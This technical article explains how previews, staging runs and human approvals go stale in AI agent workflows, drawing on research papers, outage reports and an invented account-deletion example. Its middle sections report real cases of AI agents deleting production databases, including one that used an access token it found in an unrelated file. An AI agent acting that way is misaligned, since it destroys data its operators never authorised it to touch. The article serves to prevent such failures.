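# Staging-to-production drift and check-then-commit gaps in AI agent workflows

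## How a checked action can go wrong on commit

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act, for example by querying a database, editing a file, filling in a web form or issuing a refund. When a mistake would be serious, the agent's operators usually make it test or preview an action first, and often a person must approve the action too. These precautions can fail even when everyone follows them. The test may have run on a copy of the system that differs from the real one in some way that matters, a mismatch engineers call drift. Or the real system may have changed after the test, while the agent was working out its next step or waiting for approval.

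Production is the live system, with real data and real users. Staging is a separate copy for trying out changes before they reach those users. A preview is an advance report of what an action would do, such as a plan, a list of the rows it would touch, or a dry run, which is a rehearsal that changes nothing. A check is whatever the decision to act rests on, including previews and human approval. The commit is the moment the action takes lasting effect in production, and the check-then-commit gap is the time between the check and the commit.

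*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop for web-browsing agents that is typical of agents in general. The agent observes the page, picks a next step toward its goal, applies that step to the live page and observes the result. Workflows with approval add a preview and a wait before the step is applied. In OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* documentation, a developer marks certain tools as needing approval. When the model calls one of them, the run pauses and the approver can see the tool's name and arguments. The developer's program can store the paused run in a database and load it later, and once the call is approved, the run continues from where it stopped. The agent therefore reads, plans, previews, waits and executes, and only the execution changes anything.

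### An invented example: clearing out dormant accounts

In a hypothetical example, a company asks an agent to delete all accounts that nobody has used for 24 months. The staging database holds 50,000 accounts, of which 412 match, and the agent deletes them without errors. Production holds 5,000,000 accounts, and a preview at 10:00 lists 41,200 of them for deletion. The share is 0.824 per cent in both databases, so the staging run seems representative of production.

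The preview goes to a manager, who approves it, and execution starts at 13:40. In those three hours and forty minutes, 37 of the listed accounts have signed in again. Another 12 accounts that were not on the list now match because their last sign-in has become more than 24 months old. A fresh query at 13:40 would return 41,175 accounts, of which 41,163 were on the morning's list. The totals differ by only 25 because the two changes partly cancel, but 49 accounts are affected. None of this required an attack or a mistake, and the 12 new accounts came to match without any change to the database.

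### A different place, or an earlier time

The agent's two checks can fail for different reasons. The staging run shows that the deletion works on staging's data. If staging differs from production in a way that matters, the deletion could go wrong even if the agent commits one second after the run. The 10:00 preview describes production itself, but only as it stood at 10:00. Production may have changed since then, and even a perfect staging copy would not fix that problem.

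To tell the failures apart, it helps to ask whether the action would have gone wrong had it run in production the instant the check finished. If it would have, the wait is not to blame. In practice the two often come together, because many staging copies start from older production data and so differ in both place and time. (Acting on production by accident is something else again. The agent that deleted the production database of the software company PocketOS while at work on a staging task, as Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reported, was not carrying out a change that had passed in staging.)

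*Approved Too Late* (2026), a paper on self-adjusting systems that use a language model as the guard, makes the same distinction for approvals, between whether an action is acceptable when it is checked and whether the approval still holds when the system applies the action. According to the paper, earlier research has mostly dealt with the first question.

One well-documented failure caused by the delay between check and commit involved no AI agent. On the night of 19 October 2025, customers in Amazon's Northern Virginia region lost their connections to DynamoDB, a database service that many of Amazon's other cloud services depend on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the fault to a race between two copies of a program that maintains DNS records, which map a service's name to network addresses. A planner keeps producing new address plans, and three independent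 workers apply them. Before starting on a plan, a worker checks once that the plan is newer than the one in force.

One worker passed that check and then ran into unusual delays. Meanwhile, the planner produced many newer plans, and a second worker applied one of the newest and began cleaning up much older ones. The slow worker then wrote its old plan over the new one, relying on a check that had been correct when it was made but was now long out of date. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which had just become the live one, and every address for the service's regional endpoint disappeared. DynamoDB errors lasted until 2:40 in the morning, and knock-on faults in other services lasted until the following afternoon. The workers made each update as a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all, but this did not prevent the failure because the check was outside the transaction.

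### The file race

Computer security researchers call this kind of error a time-of-check to time-of-use error, or TOCTOU (TOCTTOU in older papers). In *Portably Solving File TOCTTOU Races with Hardness Amplification*, Tsafrir, Hertz and colleagues trace the idea to McPhee, who in 1974 described an interval between a validity check and the operation that depends on it, during which somebody can deliberately change what was checked. In *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, Bishop and Dilger (1996) also cite two research projects, from 1976 and 1978, that classed the error as a timing or synchronization flaw.

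Bishop and Dilger's standard case is a race over a file name. On Unix, some programs run with full administrator rights even when an ordinary user starts them. Suppose such a program has to save data in a file that the user has named, /tmp/X. To keep the user from writing to files they have no right to change, the program first asks the operating system whether this user may write to /tmp/X, and the answer is yes. The program then opens /tmp/X and writes. If, between those two steps, someone deletes the file and makes /tmp/X a second name for the system's password file, the program opens the password file instead. Its administrator rights allow this, and it never checked whether the user may write to that file.

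The problem arises because the operating system looks up a path such as /tmp/X again each time a program uses it, so the path can lead to a different file the next time. A file descriptor, the handle a program receives when it opens a file, stays attached to that file whatever happens to the file's name. Bishop and Dilger call it a binding flaw when a programmer wrongly assumes that a name stays bound to an object.

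They add that the flaw is exploitable only under two conditions. The program must leave an interval between check and use, and its environment must allow someone to change the relevant facts during that interval. A file in a directory that no outsider can alter is safe even if the program is badly written. The account deletion easily meets both conditions, because the interval is nearly four hours and a large number of customers can sign in at any time.

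Tsafrir and colleagues describe a file race that is even closer to the deletion job. Many sites run a script that clears old files out of a temporary directory. The script checks when someone last used a file and, if that was long enough ago, removes the file by name. If the name starts to refer to a different file between the check and the removal, the script deletes a file it never checked.

McPhee's wording described a deliberate change by an adversary. Lilienthal and Hong (2025) use a wider definition in *Mind the Gap*, which they present as the first study of TOCTOU in language-model agents. In their definition, the error arises when an adversary "(or external process)" modifies the environment between one action and the next. External processes probably matter more than adversaries to a business whose agents share a database with its customers and staff. There is little research on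 TOCTOU in agents, however, and it still leans towards attacks. Rashidi (2026) surveyed 39 papers in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* and put only two under TOCTOU. Rashidi traces both to a wider design defect, authorization that is "checked once and trusted forever", which also covers permissions that stay valid after the task that needed them has ended.

### A definition for agents

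Jiang and colleagues give the condition a precise form. Their example comes from the homepage of the magazine Forbes. The page loads, and an agent chooses a spot to click in order to go on reading. While it is still choosing, an advertisement loads over part of the page. The click goes to the same spot and opens the advertisement. In their notation, a TOCTOU vulnerability exists when

s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

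| Symbol | Meaning | In the account example |
|---|---|---|
| t_c | Check time: the agent takes the observation from which it chooses its action | 10:00 |
| t_u | Use time: the action reaches the live system | 13:40 |
| s_c, s_u | The state of the system at t_c and at t_u | The production database at 10:00 and at 13:40 |
| o_c = O(s_c) | What the agent observes of the state at check time | The preview |
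| a | The action, exactly as the agent issues it | "Delete all accounts inactive for 24 months" |
| Bind(a, s) | What the action refers to when the system is in state s | The set of accounts that the deletion would hit |

In words, the system has changed between check and use, and the same action now refers to a different target. The second condition matters more, because production changes all the time and most changes don't affect a given action. For example, a customer who corrects a postal address changes the state s without changing the set of accounts due for deletion. The first condition is strictly redundant, since Bind depends only on the action and the state and so cannot return two different targets for one state. Including it still shows where the problem comes from.

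Much depends on how the agent phrases the action. "Delete all accounts inactive for 24 months" refers to 41,200 accounts at 10:00 and to a slightly different set of 41,175 at 13:40, so the condition holds. If the agent instead issues a fixed list of 41,200 account numbers, each number refers to the same account at both times. On a narrow reading of Bind nothing has gone wrong, yet 37 of those accounts are no longer inactive. Bishop and Dilger had already allowed for this with files, where a name can come to refer to a different object or the object itself can change. Jiang and colleagues partly cover this case by letting the target be a value as well as an element on a page. For example, an agent may confirm a purchase because the price is under the user's limit, but the price then changes while the button stays in the same place.

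*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) gives an example that is hard to fit under Bind, even on a generous reading. A team may spend 10 credits a day and has spent 9. Two agents each ask to transfer 1 credit, from two different accounts. Each check finds 9 credits spent and allows the request, so both transfers go through and the team has spent 11. Each agent moved the right amount out of the right account, but the team's running total changed, and neither action named that total. Peng and Wu call this stale authorization, or stale approval when the outdated permission came from a human reviewer.

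Each of these cases involves a premise, a fact about the system that must still hold at commit for the approval to apply. A reading, a plan or an approval is stale once its premises no longer hold. A changed target, a changed total or a new sign-in can make them stale. In the account example, the manager's approval rests on a separate premise for each row of the list, that the account has had no sign-in for 24 months.

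### Why agents widen the gap

The window in the file race usually lasts milliseconds, according to an estimate quoted by Tsafrir and colleagues. An agent's window lasts seconds or sometimes longer, Jiang and colleagues explain, because after capturing a page it has to run a language model to interpret the page and choose an action, perhaps over several prompts and tool calls. The page can change during that time. Browsers offer outside programs no standard way to freeze a page, and no atomic operation that checks and clicks in one indivisible step. As a result, the ten open-source browser agents that Jiang and colleagues tested were widely vulnerable.

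The same gap opens between any two tool calls. Lilienthal and Hong manually reviewed 66 multi-step tasks from an existing test set for agents, covering banking, travel, office work and Slack messaging. In 56 of them, one call reads something and a later call relies on its not having changed. This count shows how common the exposure is, but it doesn't measure how often a change actually happens between the two calls.

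Waiting for human approval can lengthen the gap between check and commit from seconds to hours or far longer. Cloudflare's developer guide *Human-in-the-loop patterns* gives typical waits ranging from minutes, for a quick request for input, to "months or years" for approvals inside a long-running workflow. LangChain says LangGraph, its framework for building agents, can pause in the same way, saving the agent's state and waiting indefinitely until someone resumes it. This durability is useful because a paused job should survive a restart, but it also means the job resumes with the facts it had when it stopped.

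A code sample in Cloudflare's guide follows this pattern. It validates an expense claim, waits up to seven days for a person to approve it, and then processes the copy it validated at the start. The sample is harmless because it only checks that the amount is above zero, which a delay will not change. If a developer instead checked the remaining budget at the same point, the budget could change during the wait and make the approval stale. OpenAI advises developers to store a version marker with any run that may wait a while. The marker identifies the version of the agent's definitions or SDK, in case prompts, models or tools change during the wait. It does not show whether the records the action will touch have changed.

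An agent can also act on an outdated copy of something it read earlier. A model works from its context, the text of instructions, earlier steps and tool results that it receives each time it produces a step. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, point out that a tool result in that text is a snapshot, which doesn't change when its source does. In their demonstration, an agent reads a shop's configuration file and finds that free shipping starts at an order total of 100. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50 without the agent seeing the change. When asked whether an order of 60 ships free, the agent relies on the copy in its context and answers no.

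Liu and colleagues define staleness by comparing two readings of a resource. Let o_i be what the agent got when it read a resource R at step i. The observation is stale at a later step j if o_i is still in the context and differs from read_j(R), the result of reading R again at step j. The context normally contains only the older reading, so the agent can't tell from it that the resource has changed. For example, the preview of 41,200 accounts reads the same at 13:40 as it did at 10:00.

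## What a pass in staging shows about production

When the agent in the account example deletes 412 accounts in staging without an error, the company learns that the job works with staging's stored data, data volume and configuration, and with almost no concurrent use by other people or programs. To judge how much this shows about production, an engineer can first check which system the agent's commands will reach, then compare staging and production on these four conditions.

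Much of the public evidence on these differences comes from post-mortems, the reports that operators publish after an outage. They can show in detail how a fault got past testing but not how often this happens, because companies seldom write up changes that went well. The operators do not name an AI agent as the cause of the Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft outages described below, but an agent's change can run into the same differences.

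### Which system the action will reach

In 2026 several developers lost live data because an agent ran a command against production instead of a test system. One case occurred on 24 April at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Its founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in staging when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting provider Railway, using an access token from an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it also gave authority over production storage. The deletion took nine seconds and included the backups, which Railway kept in the same volume.

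When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. A language model composes such an explanation after the fact, so it is weak evidence of what led to the action. It is better established that neither the token nor the request confined the deletion to staging. Railway later recovered the database, as Abdelwahab reported on the company's blog, and changed its API so that deletions take full effect only after 48 hours.

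The outcome of a case from late July depended on a single setting. A developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands and repair the database's structure. The agent used Prisma, a tool that changes a database's structure through migrations, which are files of commands that run in order. To plan a migration, older versions of Prisma replay the earlier ones in a scratch copy called a shadow database. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), published on Prisma's blog, explains that these versions wipe the copy at the start of every run without a confirmation prompt.

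Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reported that the agent entered the live database's address for the shadow database. Prisma reset all 22 tables, which held users, reviews and nearly 130 listings. In a Reddit post quoted in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), the developer complained of losing the entire database within ten minutes. The incident database's summary gives the same cause as Antipov. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

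The wrong address can also be in place before the agent starts. On 13 July the engineer Bruno Lemos asked GPT-5.6 Sol for sample data for local testing. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1672* (2026), the agent ran the project's tests, and the clean-up afterwards emptied the production users table because the project listed the live database's address for its test database. Fortune (2026) reported that another engineer, Alexey Grigorev, lost a website's live database after a small setup mistake on a new laptop left Claude Code unable to tell the real system from duplicates that were safe to delete.

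None of these failures was drift, since nobody was relying on a staging result, and a perfect copy of production would not have saved any data. Checking the connection itself would have helped. Lemos's case shows that the name of a setting is not enough. Before running a destructive command, the agent or its tools can query the connected database for its server address, the owner's account and some fact that differs between the copies. In the account example, counting the accounts would be enough, since staging holds 50,000 and production 5,000,000.

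Such a check only works if it always runs. Credentials that production rejects are safer, because a command sent to production by mistake then only produces an error. At PocketOS, a token limited to domain management would have had that effect. But the agent found its token by looking through files, so keeping production credentials out of its reach also matters.

Prisma's newest version has a partial safeguard. Each database carries a marker for the version of its structure, and a migration runs only if the marker matches the version it was written for. Madden presents this as protection against a wrong connection string, among other mistakes. It works when staging and production are at different versions. But if staging matches production exactly, as a good staging copy should, both carry the same marker and the migration will run on either.

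### Stored data

Production usually contains combinations of data that staging lacks, and even a well-made sample will miss the rare ones. Suppose that one dormant account in 10,000 has an unsettled refund, and that deleting it causes an error. If each account has this problem with probability p, the chance of meeting it at least once in n deletions is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.0001, the problem has about a 4 per cent chance of appearing in the 412 staging deletions and a 98 per cent chance of appearing in the 41,200 production deletions, where it will occur about four times on average.

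If n trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is below roughly 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. For 412 deletions, that limit is about 0.73 per cent, so the clean staging run is still compatible with 300 failures in production. The calculation also assumes that staging's accounts are a random sample of production's, which teams can't assume if they fill staging with invented records or leave out awkward customers.

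Cloudflare, which carries internet traffic for other businesses, had a failure of this kind on 20 February 2026. Some of its customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, called prefixes, and Cloudflare announces to the rest of the internet that it can deliver traffic for them. Staff used to remove a prefix by hand when a customer asked. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a new program meant to automate this by regularly querying a central service for all prefixes awaiting deletion and then deleting them.

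The program's request included the parameter "pending_delete" without a value. The central service ignored the empty parameter and returned every prefix, and the program began to delete them all. It ran for 50 minutes before an engineer stopped it. By then it had withdrawn about 1,100 of the 4,306 customer prefixes, and some customers' services were unreachable. Restoring everything took until shortly after 23:00, about five hours after the first withdrawals.

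Cloudflare's engineers had tested the change by successfully going through the steps a customer would follow, but they did not test the program acting without a customer's request. Tuber and Trumic write that staging's data matched production "as closely as possible" but that the mock data was insufficient. They do not say what it lacked. Such a bug could stay hidden if every prefix in the test data were awaiting deletion, because the correct request and the faulty one would then return the same list.

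A test for stored data should therefore include records that the action must leave alone, and it should count them afterwards. After the staging run in the account example, 49,588 accounts should remain. A test that only checks that the 412 accounts are gone would also pass if the agent had deleted all 50,000.

An engineer can find the kinds of record that staging lacks by running read-only queries that group the 41,200 production accounts by status, type, missing values and the other records that refer to them. The pass did not cover any group that has no counterpart in staging. The engineer can add examples of the missing groups to staging by hand, or repeat the run on a recent copy of production with the personal details masked. The copy is the better test where privacy rules and cost allow it, because it also contains odd combinations that nobody thought to query.

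### Data volume

Suppose the 412 deletions take 0.4 seconds in staging. Production has 100 times as many, so if time grows in proportion, the deletions there will take 40 seconds. If the database cancels any command that runs longer than 30 seconds, the job fails even though each deletion would have worked.

The effect of the failure depends on how the agent groups the deletions. If all 41,200 are in one transaction, the database undoes the roughly 30,900 it has already processed, and only time is lost. If each deletion is permanent as soon as it finishes, those 30,900 accounts are gone and about 10,300 remain. If the 30-second limit is set in the agent's tool instead of the database, the tool reports a failure, but the database may still complete the deletion.

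Locks are a further problem, because a database locks each row that a transaction deletes until the transaction ends, and nobody else can change the row in the meantime. The first row in the list stays locked for nearly the whole run, which means 0.4 seconds in staging and up to 40 in production if nothing cancels the job. Some databases also lock differently when a job is large. SQL Server, for example, tries to replace row locks with a single lock on the whole table once one statement holds about 5,000 of them. The staging run would stay far below that number, but the production run would pass it early, and then even customers who are not on the list may have to wait.

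Running time can also grow faster than the number of accounts. Before a database deletes an account, it may have to check whether any row in another table, such as orders, still refers to it. An index on that table makes the check quick, but without one the database reads the entire table for every account it deletes. Production has 100 times as many accounts to delete. If it also has 100 times as many orders, each check reads 100 times as many rows, so the checks take 10,000 times as much work in total.

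Even a small share of such work in staging can dominate in production. Suppose that 0.36 of the 0.4 seconds grows in proportion and only 0.04 seconds goes on reading the unindexed table. If the whole database is k times the size of staging, the run takes

T(k) = 0.36k + 0.04k² seconds

| Accounts in the database | Accounts to delete | Time, if all work grows in proportion | Time, if a tenth of the staging run is table reading |
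|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (staging) | 412 | 0.4 s | 0.4 s |
| 100,000 | 824 | 0.8 s | 0.88 s |
| 500,000 | 4,120 | 4 s | 7.6 s |
| 5,000,000 (production) | 41,200 | 40 s | 436 s |

Engineers can test for this by timing the job at several data sizes to see how the time grows, but the sizes must be far enough apart. Doubling staging's data reveals a difference of only 0.08 seconds, which an engineer could easily put down to chance. At ten times the size, the job takes nearly twice as long as it should, which is hard to miss. The related tables must be enlarged too, because deleting 4,120 accounts from a database with a short orders table would not show the effect. The formula also doesn't cover every kind of growth. The time can jump abruptly when data no longer fits in memory and the database has to fetch it from disk.

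If the projected time is too long, the usual remedy is to delete in batches. A batch of 1,000 accounts takes about one second if time grows in proportion, or 11 seconds with the missing index, and it holds its locks only while it runs. But if a batched deletion fails partway, some accounts stay deleted, whereas a single transaction would roll back. Batched deletion is a different action from the one that passed in staging, so it needs its own staging run.

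### Configuration

Two systems with identical data can still respond differently to the same command if their configuration differs. Configuration here includes software versions, permissions, time limits, size limits and feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on or off). In the account example, staging might have outgoing email turned off, which is sensible for a test system. If the software emails a farewell message whenever it deletes an account, the staging run will show no sign of this, and the production run will send 41,200 messages.

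Permissions are easy to overlook because people expect them to determine whether a command may run, not what it returns. Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 began with a change to permissions. The company uses a machine-learning model to judge whether a visitor is a human or a bot. Every five minutes, a database query produced a file of the features the model uses, and Cloudflare sent the file to its whole network. The query asked for a table's columns by the table's name, without specifying the database (Cloudflare, 2025).

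This worked while the account running the query could see only one database. At 11:05 engineers began giving accounts explicit access to a second one, where the underlying tables had the same names. The query then also returned duplicate columns. The file normally held about 60 features, and the software that read it had reserved memory for 200. The duplicates pushed the file past that limit, and the software crashed on machines across the network. Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all systems were back to normal at 17:06.

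Cloudflare's account does not describe what staff tested before they changed the permissions, so it is stronger evidence about configuration than about staging. It does show that one successful test can mislead. The engineers were updating the database cluster gradually, and the query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part. The network failed and recovered as bad and good files alternated. A tester who ran the query once during that period could have received a good file.

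An engineer can compare configurations by exporting the settings from both running systems and reviewing every difference. Files that record the intended settings are less reliable, because someone may have changed the live system by hand. The comparison should include the permissions of the account that will carry out the action, and the staging run should use an account with the same permissions. An agent that tests as an administrator but commits as an ordinary user may see different rows in staging and production.

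How much a limit matters depends on how close production will come to it. The limit of 200 features left ample room for 60, so a staging system with the same limit would have shown no problem until the file grew. A useful test is to exceed the staging system's limits on purpose to see whether it returns a clear refusal or crashes.

### Concurrent use

A staging system usually has few users, if any, while in production the deletion shares the database with customers, scheduled jobs and other agents. In the account example, 37 of the listed accounts signed in over three hours and forty minutes. At that rate, a deletion that holds its locks for 40 seconds has about an 11 per cent chance of making at least one of those customers wait. With the missing index and no time limit, it would hold them for 436 seconds, and the chance would rise to about 70 per cent. A scheduled job that updates every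 account is a bigger risk, because it will reach a locked row if it overlaps with the deletion.

Load matters even when nobody touches the same rows. On 29 September 2026, Microsoft updated an internal service that helps run AI models for customers in its Sweden Central region. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), the update cleared the service's caches, its stores of recently used information. This happened during the region's peak hours, so a great many requests went to a second service that normally handled only what the caches couldn't answer. Two defects in how the first service read its caches made the problem worse, and traffic to the second service rose to about 20 times its normal level.

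The second service ran out of network connections. Its health checks required a connection to the database, so working copies of the service failed the checks and the system restarted them, leaving fewer copies to handle the load. Customers had trouble from 10:03 until 15:58. Microsoft does not report what tests came before the update. But a staging system with little traffic has few requests to redirect when its caches are empty, so a test there could easily have passed.

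Another Azure incident began the following day and had two causes, each of which might have been tolerable alone. An earlier change had made a shared control service slower to process configuration requests, and a temporary restriction had been holding back operating system updates for a group of network gateways. When the restriction expired, many gateways updated and restarted within a short time, and all of them requested their configuration from the slower service. Management operations failed intermittently in more than 30 regions, and some customers temporarily lost their network connections. A staging test of the earlier change could have found the extra processing time, but only a test with a surge of requests would have shown that the delay could disrupt service.

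The most direct test replays recorded production traffic against staging, at the rate of a busy hour, while the agent performs the action. The replay should include retries, since programs usually resend unanswered requests, which adds to the load. An engineer would then check how long other requests wait, as well as whether the action succeeds.

Copying production's database does not replace this test. Madden announced a planned Prisma service that duplicates a customer's production database, tries a migration on the duplicate and reports the result, so that customers know "with certainty" whether the migration is safe. A duplicate answers most questions about stored data and volume, but it has no live users, so it can't show what happens when they and the migration need the same rows.

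If a realistic load test would cost too much, a team can reduce the risk by committing when traffic is low or by starting with a small part of production. In the account example, the agent could delete 100 accounts first, then wait for the company to check response times before continuing.

### What the test reached, and when it ended

Even with a close match on all four points, a test can't reveal a fault if it never runs the faulty code. In spring 2025, Google released new code for Service Control, the part of its cloud that checks policies and quotas. The release proceeded region by region, which should have confined any fault to a small area. According to Google's incident report, quoted in Willison (2025), the faulty code never ran during the release because only a certain kind of policy change would trigger it.

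That change came on 12 June, when somebody added a policy with unintended blank fields. Google had released the new code gradually, but its systems copied the policy around the world within seconds. The code could not handle the blank fields, and Service Control crashed repeatedly in every region.

Google concluded that a feature flag would have prevented the outage. With a flag, engineers could have turned on the new code gradually, beginning with internal projects, and the problem "would have been caught in staging", according to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) questions this, since the code had run in production for two weeks without showing the fault. Judging by the published report, the objection seems right. A flag limits how many users a fault can reach, but somebody would still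 have had to think of testing the new code with a policy that had blank fields, or with malformed policies in general.

Other faults appear only after the test has ended. Azure Front Door is the Microsoft network that routes internet traffic to customers' applications. A new configuration goes first to a small group of servers and then to larger groups, advancing only if the servers stay healthy. On 29 October 2025, a configuration passed every stage of this process and then crashed servers around the world (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025, *Azure Front Door*).

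The configuration came from a series of changes processed by two versions of the management software, which together left it in a form the servers could not handle safely. Each server loaded it, began to use it and reported success. The crash came later, when a bug was triggered as the server cleared the old configuration from memory. By then the process had also stored the new configuration as the "last known good" version, which the system restores after a failure. Reloading the servers from scratch took about four and a half hours.

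The test missed this fault because monitoring ended too soon, not because a copy differed from production, since the early stages ran on live servers. Microsoft has since made the servers finish all processing before they report success, and says that any fault of this kind will now show up within ten seconds at each stage. It also planned to give every server an isolated process that loads each new configuration first and serves no customers, so that a crash there would do no harm.

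The equivalent for an agent's action is to list what happens after the command returns. Deleting an account may queue a message for the billing system, and a nightly job may later remove the account's files. A staging run that ends after 0.4 seconds covers neither. The engineer should wait for the queue to empty and run the nightly job in staging before counting the run as a pass.

Watching for longer adds delay, though. Microsoft's additional safeguards increased the time a configuration takes to spread from between 5 and 10 minutes to about 45. A team that waits overnight for its scheduled jobs learns more about the action, but by then its staging data is another day behind production. Starting the nightly job by hand avoids most of that delay.

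## What plans, dry runs and other previews leave out

A staging run carries out the whole action on a copy of production, while most previews read production itself and stop before anything takes effect. To judge a preview, an engineer needs to know what it reads, what it computes from that, and whether the commit will reuse the result or compute it again.

### A list of affected rows

The preview in the account example is a read-only query that lists every account with no sign-in for 24 months. The list is exact when the query runs, provided the query and the deletion apply the same condition to the same database. If the agent queries a read replica, a copy of the production database that updates after a short delay, the list is slightly out of date. If the agent searches through the company's customer-service software, it may miss accounts that the software hides, such as suspended ones.

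The query only selects rows, so it doesn't trigger the other changes that deleting them would cause. Suppose the database deletes a customer's orders along with the account, and the dormant accounts average three orders each. The preview lists 41,200 rows, but the deletion removes 164,800. An engineer can look up such rules in the database schema and add a query for each, but this only covers the rules somebody thought to look for.

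The commit reuses this list only if the agent deletes by account number. A deletion by condition starts afresh.

### A trial run on a database branch

Some database services can clone a production database almost instantly. Neon, a database host, calls such a clone a branch. The branch initially shares its parent's stored data and uses extra space only for what changes. AWS clones its Aurora databases in a similar way. Databricks creates a branch instantly, whatever the size of the database, without slowing production.

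The agent can then carry out the deletion on the branch with all of production's data. This would reveal the 123,600 orders, along with any accounts that the database refuses to delete. As with any copy, conflicts with live users would not show up. (A held transaction would avoid the copy, but it would lock rows in production during the inspection.)

A branch doesn't receive changes made in production after the agent creates it, so one created at 10:00 never includes the 37 sign-ins. The agent can easily create a new branch at 13:40, but if the deletion takes 40 seconds there, the result reflects production as it was 40 seconds earlier. Neon also offers branches from a past state, which are useful for recovering lost data, so an agent should report which moment its branch represents. To commit the deletion, the agent has to run the command again in production.

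A branch isolates the data but not the services that the company's software contacts. If the software emails a farewell for each deletion and the agent runs it against a branch with email left on, 41,200 real customers get that email while their accounts still exist. Redirecting outgoing messages to a log is safer, and the log then becomes part of the preview.

### What a Terraform plan reads

Many companies describe their servers, networks and databases in text files, called the configuration, and let a program change the real ones to match. One such program, HashiCorp's Terraform, keeps a state file that links each configuration entry to a real object and records that object's attributes. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform begins a plan by reading the objects' current condition from the live system. It then compares them with the configuration and proposes what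 to create, change or destroy.

A Terraform plan covers only objects that Terraform manages. *terraform apply when external change happens* (2021) describes a network created with Terraform, to which an administrator adds a subnet by hand. The next plan shows no change, because the subnet is not in Terraform's records. If somebody later plans to delete the network, the plan will look complete, but the deletion will fail because AWS does not delete a network that still contains a subnet.

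Terraform can also detect an outside change and leave it out of the plan. In one of the 2021 tests, somebody had given a server an extra network address by hand. Terraform printed a note about the address and then reported that the infrastructure matched the configuration, which did not specify such addresses. According to IBM, newer versions print the note only if the outside change relates to something Terraform proposes to modify. A current version would probably not print the note in this case, so a plan without one does not prove that nothing was changed outside Terraform.

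Some values exist only after the commit, such as the address of a server that Terraform has yet to create. Missing values can also make a plan list too many updates. HashiCorp's *Inaccurate modifications in the Terraform plan* describes configurations in which Terraform must repeat a lookup after changing a related object. The result isn't available during planning, so Terraform marks everything that depends on it for a possible update. If the lookup returns the same value as before, those updates never happen. Reviewers who often see such false updates may start to skim past real ones.

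The agent can also narrow the plan through the options it chooses. With "-refresh=false", Terraform doesn't read the current state of the real infrastructure, so the plan ignores outside changes. With "-target", Terraform plans only for the selected objects and their dependencies. An agent may use either option to save time, so the approver should see the exact command as well as its output.

Terraform's commit uses the earlier plan only if the agent saved it to a file and passes that file to "apply". HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* explains that without a file, Terraform makes a new plan and asks for approval. With a saved file, it carries out the stored plan without asking, because it treats passing the file as approval. It is risky for an agent to show a person one plan, get a yes, and then run "apply" with the "-auto-approve" option and no file, because Terraform then makes a second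 plan and carries it out before anyone has read it.

### When Terraform refuses a saved plan

Terraform rejects an outdated saved plan with the error "Saved plan is stale". In kansberry's HashiCorp forum thread, *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, a user called apparentlymart explained that each stored version of the state, called a snapshot, has a lineage and a serial. The lineage is an identifier that Terraform chooses once, for the first snapshot in a series. The serial is a whole number that increases with each new snapshot. A saved plan contains the lineage and serial of the snapshot it started from, and Terraform applies the plan only if both match those of the latest snapshot.

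In a reply to sc250024 in *Terraform state schema*, apparentlymart describes the typical case, in which two people each save a plan and one of them applies theirs. That changes the state's serial number, so Terraform refuses to apply the other plan. According to the same reply, this is an implementation detail that later versions may change.

The comparison is therefore between Terraform's records at two times. It does not involve the live system, and Terraform does not read the live objects again before it applies a saved plan. Suppose a plan starts from serial 57:

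| Event between plan and apply | Latest serial | What Terraform does with the saved plan |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57 | Applies it |
| A colleague applies an unrelated change through the same state file | 58 | Refuses it |
| A colleague runs Terraform, which finds nothing to change | 57 | Applies it |
| A colleague resizes a server by hand in the cloud provider's console | 57 | Applies it |

The check is too strict in the second row, because an unrelated change leaves the plan's premises intact, and too lenient in the last. The third row is based on apparentlymart's explanation, but kansberry reported the error after a run that had changed nothing, and nobody in the thread established why.

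One of the 2021 tests covers the last row. The tester saved a plan to resize a server from t2.micro to t2.medium, changed the server by hand to t2.small, and then applied the plan. Terraform made it a t2.medium without an error. The write-up describes this as a good result because the server ended up as planned. But if a colleague had chosen the smaller size for a reason between the plan and the commit, the commit would have undone a decision that the approver never saw. An outside change to something the plan does not touch stays in place, even if it makes the plan a bad idea.

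An agent can partly reduce this gap by running "terraform apply -refresh-only" just before the commit. This updates the state file to match the live objects without changing any infrastructure. If the refresh records a difference, the state file's serial number should go up and Terraform should reject the saved plan. The method still misses changes to objects that Terraform does not manage and any changes made after the refresh.

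### A correct plan from the wrong state file

A plan can be wrong from the start if the state file is missing or out of date. *How I Dropped Our Production Database* describes such a case, the database loss that Fortune reported. It began on the evening of 26 February 2026, when the engineer, Grigorev, had Claude Code use Terraform to add a new website to an existing setup that also ran the DataTalks.Club course platform, with two and a half years of student work. Claude had advised keeping the two separate, but sharing the setup would save perhaps 5 to 10 dollars a month.

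Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing objects, so it didn't look them up in AWS. It planned to create everything, as it would for an empty account. Grigorev thought the list of new objects was suspiciously long and stopped the run, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

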